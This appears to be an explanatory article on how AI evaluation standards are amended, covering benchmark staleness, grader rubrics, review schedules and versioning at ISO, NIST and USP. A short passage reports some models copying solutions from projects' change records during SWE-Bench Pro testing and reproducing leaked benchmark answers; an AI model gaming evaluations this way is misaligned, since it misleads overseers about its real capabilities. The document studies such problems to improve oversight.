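# Amending AI evaluation standards without letting acceptance criteria drift

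## What an AI evaluation standard consists of, and how its acceptance criteria drift

An AI evaluation standard specifies which tests an AI model takes, how testers run them, and which results count as acceptable. Developers and regulators rely on these standards to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs first. The standards need regular amendment because models become too capable for the existing tests, test questions leak into training data, and researchers learn more about the risks. But a revision that seems routine can also change which results count as acceptable, even when nobody proposed that change.

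### The parts of a standard

A standard has five parts, illustrated here with an invented standard for programming ability. The *risk claim* is the claim about the world that the other parts support, in this case that a model below a certain level of skill cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The *test suite* is a set of 200 programming tasks. The *scoring and elicitation rules* define when a task counts as solved and how much prompting, tooling and computing effort testers use to bring out the model's best performance. The *threshold* is 50% of the tasks. The *decision rule* ties the threshold to an action, requiring the developer to add safeguards before release if the model reaches 50%. A model therefore passes by scoring below the threshold. "Below 50% on this suite" is the *acceptance criterion*, the rule for deciding from the evidence whether a model passes.

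Few real standards are this tidy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares companies' thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and most rest on descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk, for example, applies when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. Decision rules can also have two stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out a scheme for the large AI companies in which crossing a capability threshold triggers closer assessment. A separate threshold for the risk that remains after safeguards then determines whether the developer may deploy the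 model or train it further.

How far a standard binds anyone depends on who issued it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish documents that organisations adopt voluntarily, unless a contract or law makes them compulsory. AI companies publish their own standards, called frontier safety frameworks, which state what safeguards their most advanced models need once they have certain capabilities. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies choose to sign, commits them to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.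 In both cases the company still picks the thresholds. A developer covered by the California law therefore changes part of its own legal duty when it amends its framework, so an unnoticed change of meaning matters more than it did when the framework was only a promise.

### Drift and staleness

*Drift* is a change in what passing a standard implies about risk, when nobody has decided on and justified that change. A standard is *stale* when its tests or thresholds no longer track the risk that prompted them.

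An evaluation standard can become outdated even if nobody changes it. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, which is a suite of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. It became a common benchmark for new models. By February 2026, it was no longer a good measure because models had increasingly been trained on its material, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI recommended a harder suite, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an OpenAI audit from later that year, then put the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at about 30%, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped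 the suite from its coding index in mid-June. Outdated standards need revision, but much of the drift in acceptance criteria occurs when standards are revised.

Drift can run in either direction. A standard has loosened if a passing verdict now allows more risk than before, and tightened if it allows less. Tightening also causes problems, because developers then pay for safeguards that the risk claim does not require, and two equally capable models are treated differently because one was tested a year later.

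### Four routes

Acceptance criteria drift when someone edits the threshold, when the tests change but the threshold doesn't, when scoring or elicitation changes, or when people interpret the same wording differently.

An edit to the threshold is the easiest to spot, since anyone can compare the two versions. Anthropic has made such edits repeatedly since 2023. An open edit with a stated reason is a deliberate decision. Drift occurs when drafters present a change as a clarification but it also changes the threshold. Suppose a company replaced "tools available in 2021" with "currently available tools". The new phrase reads like an update, but from then on every rival's release would raise the level of help that counts as additional.

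Drift is harder to see when the tests change but the threshold stays the same. Suppose reviewers of the invented standard find that 40 of its 200 tasks are faulty because their scoring scripts reject every answer. Deleting those tasks is plainly right. But consider a model that solved 90 tasks on the old suite, which gave it a score of 45% and meant it needed no safeguards. It still solves the same 90 tasks after the deletion, but its score rises to 56% because only 160 tasks remain.

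| | Original suite | Revised suite, limit left at 50% | Revised suite, limit moved to 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Solved tasks that trigger safeguards | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Model that solves 90 tasks | 45%, no safeguards | 56%, safeguards | 56%, no safeguards |

Keeping the old limit of 100 solved tasks requires raising the percentage to 62.5%. Leaving it at 50% lowers the limit to 80 tasks, and comparing the two versions' threshold paragraphs would not reveal the change because the paragraphs are identical.

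The right limit depends on what the drafters meant by 50%. If they chose it because 100 solved tasks matched the level of skill they feared, 62.5% preserves their judgment. If they meant half of all workable tasks, the faulty tasks had made the original limit higher than they intended, and 50% of the remaining 160 is correct. Either choice is defensible with a stated reason, but the criterion drifts if nobody chooses. Keeping the percentage fixed can also loosen a standard. If 40 unsolvable tasks were added to the original 200, a model that solved 110 would fall from 55% to 46% and escape the safeguards. The conversion is simple here only because every model failed all the tasks in question. When models solved some of the deleted tasks, or new ones are added, finding the equivalent score takes statistical linking.

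OpenAI's cleaning of SWE-bench is a real example of this. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague problem statements and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three people reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to discard it. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original suite and 33.2% of the new one. Some of the rise may come from an easier mix, since the new suite has a smaller share of tasks that would take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect from removing impossible tasks. At the time, OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several tests for its "Medium" level of autonomy risk. If it had set a fixed limit of 25% on the benchmark, GPT-4o would have crossed it without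 any change to the model.

Faulty tasks can also raise scores. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found some tests that enforced details missing from the instructions and others that covered so little that incomplete fixes passed. Removing tasks with lenient tests would lower scores, so it is hard to predict whether scores will rise or fall overall without running the models again. The shift can be small. METR (2026) added, modified and removed tasks in the suite it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It also changed its testing software. The new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because the intervals were wide, and another 19 models have only their old estimates.

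Changes in scoring and elicitation can move results further than changes in tasks. GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to files and tools. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffolding, environments and token limits for *SWE-bench Verified*, which raised scores significantly, according to the log for its benchmark page. It gave the benchmark a new version number, re-ran key models and left the older results off its default graph. Statistical corrections can also change results. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, and its time horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models moved less. Any fixed limit in hours would have become more lenient, especially for the newest models, which are the most important for a safety standard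 to catch.

Many evaluations now use a language model as the grader, which gives scoring more ways to change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up medical visits. Changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A vendor can also update the underlying model without changing the product name, which changes the scoring without any action by the people responsible for the standard.

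The rubric, the list of checks that the grader applies, seems to matter more than the choice of grader. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models grade security reports whose flaws the researchers had planted. A report passed only if it met every check. Hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports, and model-written checks passed 2 to 8%. Swapping the grader changed the rate by a few points. Small errors compound under such a rule. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and their errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ of the correct reports will pass, or about 60%.

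Asgari and colleagues then asked a model to review the rubrics for ambiguity and gaps, four rounds in a row. When the model started from the hand-written rubric, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because the model added demands that the task had never included, such as advice on fixing the problem. When it started from a rubric already corrected against labelled examples, the same instruction made the rubric more lenient. The model deleted an open-ended check for completeness, in one case calling it vague, and the rubric's catch rate for omissions that its author had not anticipated fell from 100% to 25.0% and 8.3%. This is a nearly pure case of drift, because the request was for clearer wording and nobody had asked for a different standard. In a test of dangerous capability, a stricter rubric produces a looser standard,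 because a grader that rejects correct answers makes the model look weaker than it is.

The graders in that experiment were all Anthropic's Claude models. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that cheap graders match expensive ones as long as they have a rubric, and that scores inflate without one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for health conversations and kept the answers fixed, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did in the pairs involving the Gemma model, and 32.2% in those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and its errors may explain some of the failures. Still, an amended criterion has no effect if the grader ignores it, so whoever amends a rubric has to check that verdicts change accordingly.

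### When the same words change their meaning

People can also come to read a criterion differently without anyone editing it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, small study of nine practitioners who build products on language models. They wrote criteria for a model's answers and graded samples with a thumbs up or down. For most of them, the model's task was to extract the names of entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, had a rule that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they marked down any answer that broke it even once. After seeing how much the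 answers varied, they wanted the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Shared wording also hid disagreements between participants. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but one took it to mean that "#Nike" should yield no entity, and another that it should yield "Nike" without the symbol.

Shankar and colleagues named the phenomenon criteria drift. They acknowledge that their sample was small, and sessions of about an hour left little time for repeated rounds. They doubt that more time would have made the criteria stable, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced.

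Later work supports part of this. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing model answers. The criteria shifted again, and they also converged as people began to require features that the answers already had, such as bulleted lists or a verdict in the opening lines. Experts still added criteria to correct mistakes they noticed, so the answers were not the only influence on the standard. But the convergence is worrying for safety work, where a reviewer's sense of what is acceptable could shift toward what current models do.

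Evidence for a steady shift over time is weaker. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not significantly change how they weighed originality, clarity and the other criteria. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. These data don't establish the common direction that "drifts" in the title implies, but inconsistency of that size is enough to change a verdict that rests on a handful of people.

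None of these studies involved a safety threshold, but it seems fair to infer that their findings apply to one, because the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in OpenAI's threshold is far more open to interpretation than "proper noun" is.

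## Deciding when a standard is due for amendment

An organisation can review its evaluation standard on fixed dates, or whenever an event suggests that the standard is outdated. Fixed-date reviews are predictable, and nobody can bring one forward or put it off to suit a particular model. But a test that stops working a month after one review stays in force until the next. Event-triggered reviews are faster, but somebody has to watch for the events. Whoever can call a review also controls its timing, and a developer whose new model is about to cross a threshold has a reason to call one.

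### How ISO and NIST schedule reviews

ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years to check whether it is still current and used internationally, and the responsible committee can start a review sooner if it sees a need. The committee then confirms the standard, amends or revises it, or withdraws it. Even very widely used standards can be confirmed. Millions of organisations follow ISO 9001, on quality management, and its committee kept the 2015 edition after a review, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check*.

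The European standards body CEN also reviews its standards every five years, but it lets more parties call an early review. CEN's *Review of European Standards* lists its technical committees, its members and the European Commission among them. This makes it harder for one interested group to control the timing of reviews.

NIST has a looser plan for its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a "living document" that the agency intends to review regularly, with a formal round of public input by 2028.

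There is little evidence that ISO or NIST has sped up its reviews for AI. ISO gives its AI standards the same five-year review limit as all its others. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023 and need not be reviewed until late 2028. NIST is already working on a revision, ahead of its timetable, but its notice cites the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Because that revision responds to a change in political priorities, it tells us little about how quickly NIST would respond to an outdated test.

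Slow review cycles do less harm to standards that give general guidance on risk than to standards with a test suite. Advice to measure a system's reliability stays sound as models improve, but a limit of 50% on 200 particular tasks may not. A standard that contains both can set a shorter review cycle for its tests.

### Signs that a test suite is stale

High scores are the most visible sign that a standard is due for amendment. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The tools may account for some of the increase, but it covers most of the exam's scoring range and took 22 months. An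 organisation that wrote the exam into a standard in early 2025 and reviewed it every five years would not hold its first review until 2030.

A score of 74.2% leaves at most about a quarter of the exam for measuring further progress, and less if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026. The two scores come from different models, so they don't show whether the refinement made the exam easier or harder, but the 68% suggests that HLE-Diamond also has limited room for measuring progress.

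Auditing the tasks that models fail gives a better estimate of the highest achievable score. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI took the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the suite. A model that solved all the remaining tasks would therefore score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about three points to gain rather than the apparent 19.

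A suite can also stop being useful well before scores reach the ceiling, if it has too few hard tasks to tell strong models apart. This happened to the suite METR uses to estimate time horizons. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. When METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That result could not have shown whether the model had crossed a 24-hour threshold in a standard. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR has since added longer tasks. For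 a standard with a threshold, the width of the confidence interval near the threshold is a better measure of saturation than the raw score.

Estimates of how many tasks in a benchmark are faulty vary with the reviewer and the definition of a fault. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and separately had engineers review them. The agents judged 27.4% of the whole suite broken, and the engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit posted on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. That estimate is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with lenient tests. A standard that calls for a review once 20% of tasks are faulty therefore has to define a fault and name who judges it.

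Leaked answers take more work to detect. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about SWE-bench Verified over 15 turns per task, while a grader model rated how much information about each task they revealed beyond what GPT-5 had given them. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a task's identification number. Checking whether a model solves tasks that should be nearly impossible takes less work. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's release notes that the task required but never mentioned.

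These checks show that answers leaked, but estimating how many points the leaks added requires unpublished tasks of similar difficulty. Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis found some models on SWE-Bench Pro copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

The remaining sign is a change in the threat model, the account of how a harm could come about. This change doesn't show up in scores, because the tests can still work as designed. The invented standard for programming ability assumes that a model attacks on its own. But developers are already experimenting with software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and Cotra points out that a month-long project is easier to divide among workers than an hour-long one. Cotra doubts that teams can fully make up for the limits of each agent, but expects they might work for a surprisingly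 large class of software projects. A test of one agent working alone would miss what a team could do. Drafters can check for such gaps by listing the assumptions behind the risk claim, such as the number of agents, their tools and the user's skill, and then rerunning a sample of tests with one assumption changed. If the verdict changes, the suite no longer covers the risk.

### What delay costs

METR's figures show roughly how much model capabilities can change between reviews. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. According to Cotra, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so the table also gives the result for a seven-month doubling time.

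| Time between reviews | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth at that pace | Growth with a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 104,000 times | 380 times |

At the recent pace, task length would triple even within six months, the testing interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024 to replace its three-month one. Five years is too long in either column for a standard that depends on a particular test suite.

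But the bottom row also shows that this arithmetic is not a forecast. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 104,000 gives 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. No evaluator could time a human on such a task. The measure may lose its meaning long before then because, as Cotra argues, very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 also multiplies the five-year result by more than 270.

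The same proportional increase in task length can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the models. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a 32-fold rise in task length is, by itself, weak evidence of how much more dangerous a model has become.

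The trend may not carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, although newer models had risen from clearly below METR's bar to borderline (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. These ratios are rough because the extrapolations convert scores from a different index, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

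The rate at which time horizons double seems fairly reliable for the kind of task METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So METR's data are a better guide to how often a standard needs review than to whether a particular model has crossed a limit set in hours.

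### The case for leaving a standard alone

Frequent amendment also has drawbacks, including making scores harder to compare over time. The rise from 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is informative because the exam stayed recognisably the same. If its makers had replaced the questions every six months, a regulator could not easily tell whether scores had risen because models improved or because the questions changed.

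People also need time to comply. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, with six runs on each task and human checks for cheating. With each new suite, evaluators must repeat that work for any older model they want to compare, and developers may need far longer to build new safeguards. The tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes a hypothetical set of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. If two specialists attempted each task, the work would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

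A hurried replacement can be worse than the original, and proof that the old suite failed doesn't show that the new one is sound. SWE-Bench Pro improved on SWE-bench Verified by showing fewer signs of leaked answers, but about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of Verified's tasks were broken, but it audited only part of that suite, so Verified may have been just as bad.

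The strongest reason to keep a safety standard stable is that stability leaves less room to revise a rule just when it starts to constrain a developer. A threshold has little effect while every model is far below it. Once a model gets close, the developer faces delays and extra safeguards, and so has a reason to look for flaws in the test. Some of those flaws will be real, so a ban on amendments near the threshold would go too far, because it would keep bad tests in force when their results matter most.

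### Separating a stale test from an inconvenient threshold

A stale test and an inconvenient threshold are easy to confuse, because a model that saturates a suite usually crosses the threshold as well. The developer can then truthfully say that the suite no longer measures much, while the standard's authors can truthfully say that it has just done its job. This procedure keeps the two claims apart:

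1. The developer applies the current version first, records the verdict and puts any required safeguards in place while the review goes on. Calling the test stale then brings no immediate advantage.
2. Reviewers look for evidence that would count against the test whatever the model had scored, such as faulty tasks, leaked answers, a confidence interval too wide to place the model, or a failed assumption in the threat model. Ideally the standard has already set the level of each that triggers a review.
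3. Auditors examine tasks that the model solved as well as tasks that it failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on failures, which is a sensible way to find impossible tasks but mostly turns up faults that lower scores. Auditing only successes would mostly turn up leaks and lenient tests, which raise them.
4. If the evidence concerns the tests, the drafters replace them and preserve what the threshold meant. If the complaint is that the threshold is too costly or catches too many models, whoever wants to move it needs new evidence about the risk itself. That proposal gets its own decision, and any relaxation does not apply to the model that prompted it.
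5. If neither complaint holds up, the reviewers confirm the standard and record their reasons.

The choice of tasks to audit can decide whether a model needs safeguards. Suppose a model solves 110 of the invented standard's 200 tasks. Its score of 55% is above the 50% limit, so the safeguards apply, but its developer says the suite is stale. Auditors check the 110 solved tasks and find that the answers to 24 had leaked. Removing those tasks lowers the score to 86 of 176, or 49%, and the safeguards no longer apply. The auditors then check the 90 failed tasks and find ten that no model could solve. Removing those too raises the score to 86 of 166, or 52%. The developer was right that the suite needed repair, but if the drafters meant the limit to be half of all sound tasks, the model still needs the safeguards.

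## Classifying the change and numbering the new version

After deciding what to change, drafters have to classify the change. Standards bodies correct misprints through a quick process and add requirements through a slower one, in which more people vote and outsiders have time to object. A new requirement misclassified as a correction can therefore take effect before the people it affects have seen it. Many users will see only an amendment's version number, so the number should show whether old results still count.

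### Corrections, amendments and new editions at ISO

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), recently rewrote their shared procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026). The new rules took effect on 5 October 2026, the date Rossi (2026) announced in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

The quickest route is a correction. It fixes an error or ambiguity that the drafters introduced by accident and that could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. Drafters may not use it to update outdated information. The committee's chair and manager confirm the error, and the chief executive's office decides whether to issue the correction, without a vote by ISO's members, the national standards bodies. ISO then publishes a list of the corrections, called a corrigendum, and a corrected copy of the standard.

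An amendment changes part of a standard, and the rest stays closed to comment. A revision reopens the whole text and produces a new edition. Both normally need two votes by ISO's national bodies: a 12-week vote in which they can submit comments, and a six-week vote on the final text. If the first vote passes and the draft needs no technical changes, ISO skips the second. To pass, each vote needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. When only participating members vote, the limit on votes against is the stricter condition because it requires at least 75% in favour.

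A standard can have at most two amendments, and a third leads to a new edition, so users don't have to piece together the current rules from many documents. But an amendment also updates the standard's "stability date", the date by which the committee must review it. Stability dates replace ISO's current system of reviews from May 2027. They can be up to five years away for a first edition and up to 12 years away after each confirmation. Amending one paragraph could therefore postpone the review of a test suite, even though nobody was allowed to comment on the test suite during the amendment.

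The new rules also introduce clarifications, which are answers to questions from testing laboratories or certification bodies about how a provision applies. The responsible group must answer within four weeks of accepting a question, and the answer may not add or change any requirement. That limit is hard to enforce for a criterion like "meaningful assistance", because an answer about a borderline case can decide whether a model passes. Clarifications could therefore lead to the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described.

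ISO document names show the class of each change. IEC (2020) lists the first corrigendum to the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 30141 as ISO/IEC 30141:2018/COR1:2020. The next edition is ISO/IEC 30141:2024. But the names don't show whether a product that met the old text still meets the new one.

### Version numbers and errata at NIST

NIST gives its AI Risk Management Framework a two-part version number. The first part changes with a major revision and the second with a minor one, and a table records the date and content of each change. NIST does not define "major", so its staff have to judge whether a change makes the next version 1.1 or 2.0.

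NIST has a more formal process for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which bind US government agencies and mostly concern computer security. A full revision requires a public notice, a comment period and the approval of the Secretary of Commerce. NIST published a draft revision of its digital signature standard, FIPS 186-4, in October 2019, took comments for about three months and issued FIPS 186-5 in February 2023. The new version no longer approves DSA, an older method, for creating signatures, so a product that relied on DSA could pass under the old version and fail under the new one.

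When NIST reissued its encryption standard FIPS 197 in May 2023, it made editorial improvements but did not change the algorithm. It kept the standard's number and added the suffix "upd1". NIST has also allowed for minor changes of substance in small updates, as in the errata table of SP 800-171, its security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information.

### Four routes at the US Pharmacopeia

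The US Pharmacopeia (USP) is an independent organisation that publishes quality standards for medicines. Its standard for a particular drug is called a monograph and sets out tests and acceptance criteria, much as an AI evaluation standard does. According to USP's *Identifying Official Text*, drugs sold in the United States must comply with the relevant monograph, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this.

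| Route | Purpose | Public comment | When it becomes official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errata | Text that differs from what the committee approved, and minor clarifications | Not required | On a date set by USP |
| Revision bulletin | Changes that cannot wait, such as compliance problems | Not required | Within days or about a month of posting |
| Interim revision announcement | Changes needed sooner than the ordinary route allows | 90 days | Often about five weeks after posting |
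| Ordinary revision | Other changes | At least 90 days | Normally six months after publication |

Interim and ordinary revisions first appear as proposals in *Pharmacopeial Forum*, a free online journal that USP publishes every two months. A committee of experts then votes. According to USP's *Rules and Procedures of the 2025-2030 Council of Experts* (2026), members with a conflict of interest may not vote. USP's *FAQs* put both the quorum and the majority needed at 51%.

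The first three routes in the table are "accelerated", and they also normally need the committee's vote. They mainly shorten the time outsiders have to respond. Anyone can appeal an ordinary revision within 60 days or ask USP to postpone it, but accelerated revisions allow neither. USP can use these routes for errors, outdated facts, compliance problems and threats to patients, such as the contaminated heparin that led it to change its tests in 2008.

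Accelerated revisions can still take months. The trade news item *Proposed Revision of USP Chapter &lt;711&gt; Dissolution Canceled* gave the timetable for an interim revision of USP's chapter on how tablets dissolve. USP would propose it in November 2022, take comments until the end of January and make it official in May 2023 at the earliest. USP posted the approved text on 31 March 2023 and made it official on 1 May. Other interim revisions have waited much longer between posting and taking effect, including one on labelling that USP posted in July 2020 and made official in September 2023.

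*USP Errata Process* (Gaskin, 2021) reports that USP published an average of 136 errata a year from 2018 to 2022, and that about 45% of them clarified the text without correcting an actual error. Substantive errors with a broad impact are supposed to go through another route, but USP decides this case by case. Even a trivial erratum can come with a long notice period. *USP Announces Corrections to General Chapter &lt;1132.1&gt;* (2025) describes one that removed the word "Residual" from the name of a laboratory method and gave users three months before it took effect.

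### Dated and undated references

A standard can also change through the documents it borrows requirements from. If a reference is dated, as in "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", only that edition applies under ISO/IEC rules. An undated reference means the latest edition, including amendments and corrections, according to a template reproduced in Electric Book Works' *Normative references*.

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks in the invented programming suite, but doesn't specify a version. When the suite's maintainers delete the 40 faulty tasks, the threshold falls from 100 solved tasks to 80 that same day. The law's amendment history doesn't show this change because the text of the law is the same. If the law had cited version 1, the threshold would still be 100 of 200 tasks, but the faulty tasks and any whose answers had leaked would also still count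 until the legislature acted.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, takes its vocabulary from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989. Because the reference is dated, a new definition in a later edition has no effect on 42001 until the committee updates the reference. By contrast, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. If NIST rewrites the profile, the conditions for that defence change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

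When standards cite a document without a date, one revision to that document can affect many of them. Many USP monographs, for example, cite a general chapter by number, such as chapter 621 on chromatography, a method for separating the substances in a sample. The citation makes the chapter binding for the drug the monograph covers, so revising the chapter can change the requirements for every drug whose monograph cites it.

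A dated reference freezes a criterion only if everything the cited edition relies on is frozen too. That edition may itself contain undated references. In AI testing, a suite with a fixed version may still send answers to a commercial grader model that its vendor updates without notice.

### How test software numbers its tasks

Maintainers of AI test software face the same problem on a smaller scale, because they constantly edit tasks. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI that runs many public benchmarks, gives each task a version number and prints it next to the score. According to its guide, contributors should raise the number and add a changelog entry when they change a task. The guide's sample entry describes a fix to answer-extraction code that had made models look weaker than they were.

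Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained by the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, uses versions such as "2-A". The number goes up when a change makes new scores incomparable with old ones. The letter changes when people have to run the task differently, for example because an option has a new name. This scheme is more useful for a safety standard than a distinction between major and minor edits, since fixing one character in a scoring script can make old scores incomparable, while rewriting the whole script for speed may not.

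Numbering each task separately also limits confusion. If a 200-task suite had only one number, users could not tell from it whether an update had changed one task or all of them. *Recent Changes to the USP* describes a similar system, in which each document has an identifier that changes only when USP revises that document.

A task's version number is still not enough to reproduce a result. The record also has to cover how testers ran and scored the model:

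| What to record | Example | What could change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suite version | Version 2-A, 160 tasks | Tasks and correct answers |
| Scorer | Test scripts, or the grader's exact model version and full rubric | What counts as solved |
| Prompt | Complete text, including standing instructions | How well the model understands the task |
| Tools | Scaffold version, file access, internet access | What the model can do |
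| Compute budget | 1 million tokens and one attempt per task | How long the model can keep trying |

Testers should also record the exact version of the model and keep its raw answers. They can then apply a new scoring rule to the saved answers in minutes. A change to the prompt, tools or budget requires running the model again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it.

### Would any past verdict flip?

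ISO, NIST and USP classify changes partly by size and partly by purpose, but neither size nor purpose reliably predicts how a change will affect a verdict. USP's errata, for instance, restore what the committee meant to approve, but they can correct equations used in analyses (BioPharm International, 2019), and a corrected equation can turn a pass into a fail. Other errata change a number without affecting any verdict. Gaskin gives the example of a molecular weight that changed from 360.91 to 360.89 in a part of the monograph that sets no requirements.

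A better way to classify a change to an AI evaluation standard is to apply the old and new versions to the same past evidence. If any model's verdict differs, the change is substantive, even if it alters only a few words.

Medicine has precedents for this. The US, European and Japanese pharmacopoeias treat a shared text as harmonised when testing a product by it gives "the same results and the same accept/reject decision", according to USP. They use this definition to compare regions, but it works equally well for comparing versions. USP's *Revision Bulletins* describes an even closer precedent. Since 2012, a bulletin that fixes a compliance problem has been able to take effect on the first day of the next month, as long as it does not make another approved manufacturer noncompliant.

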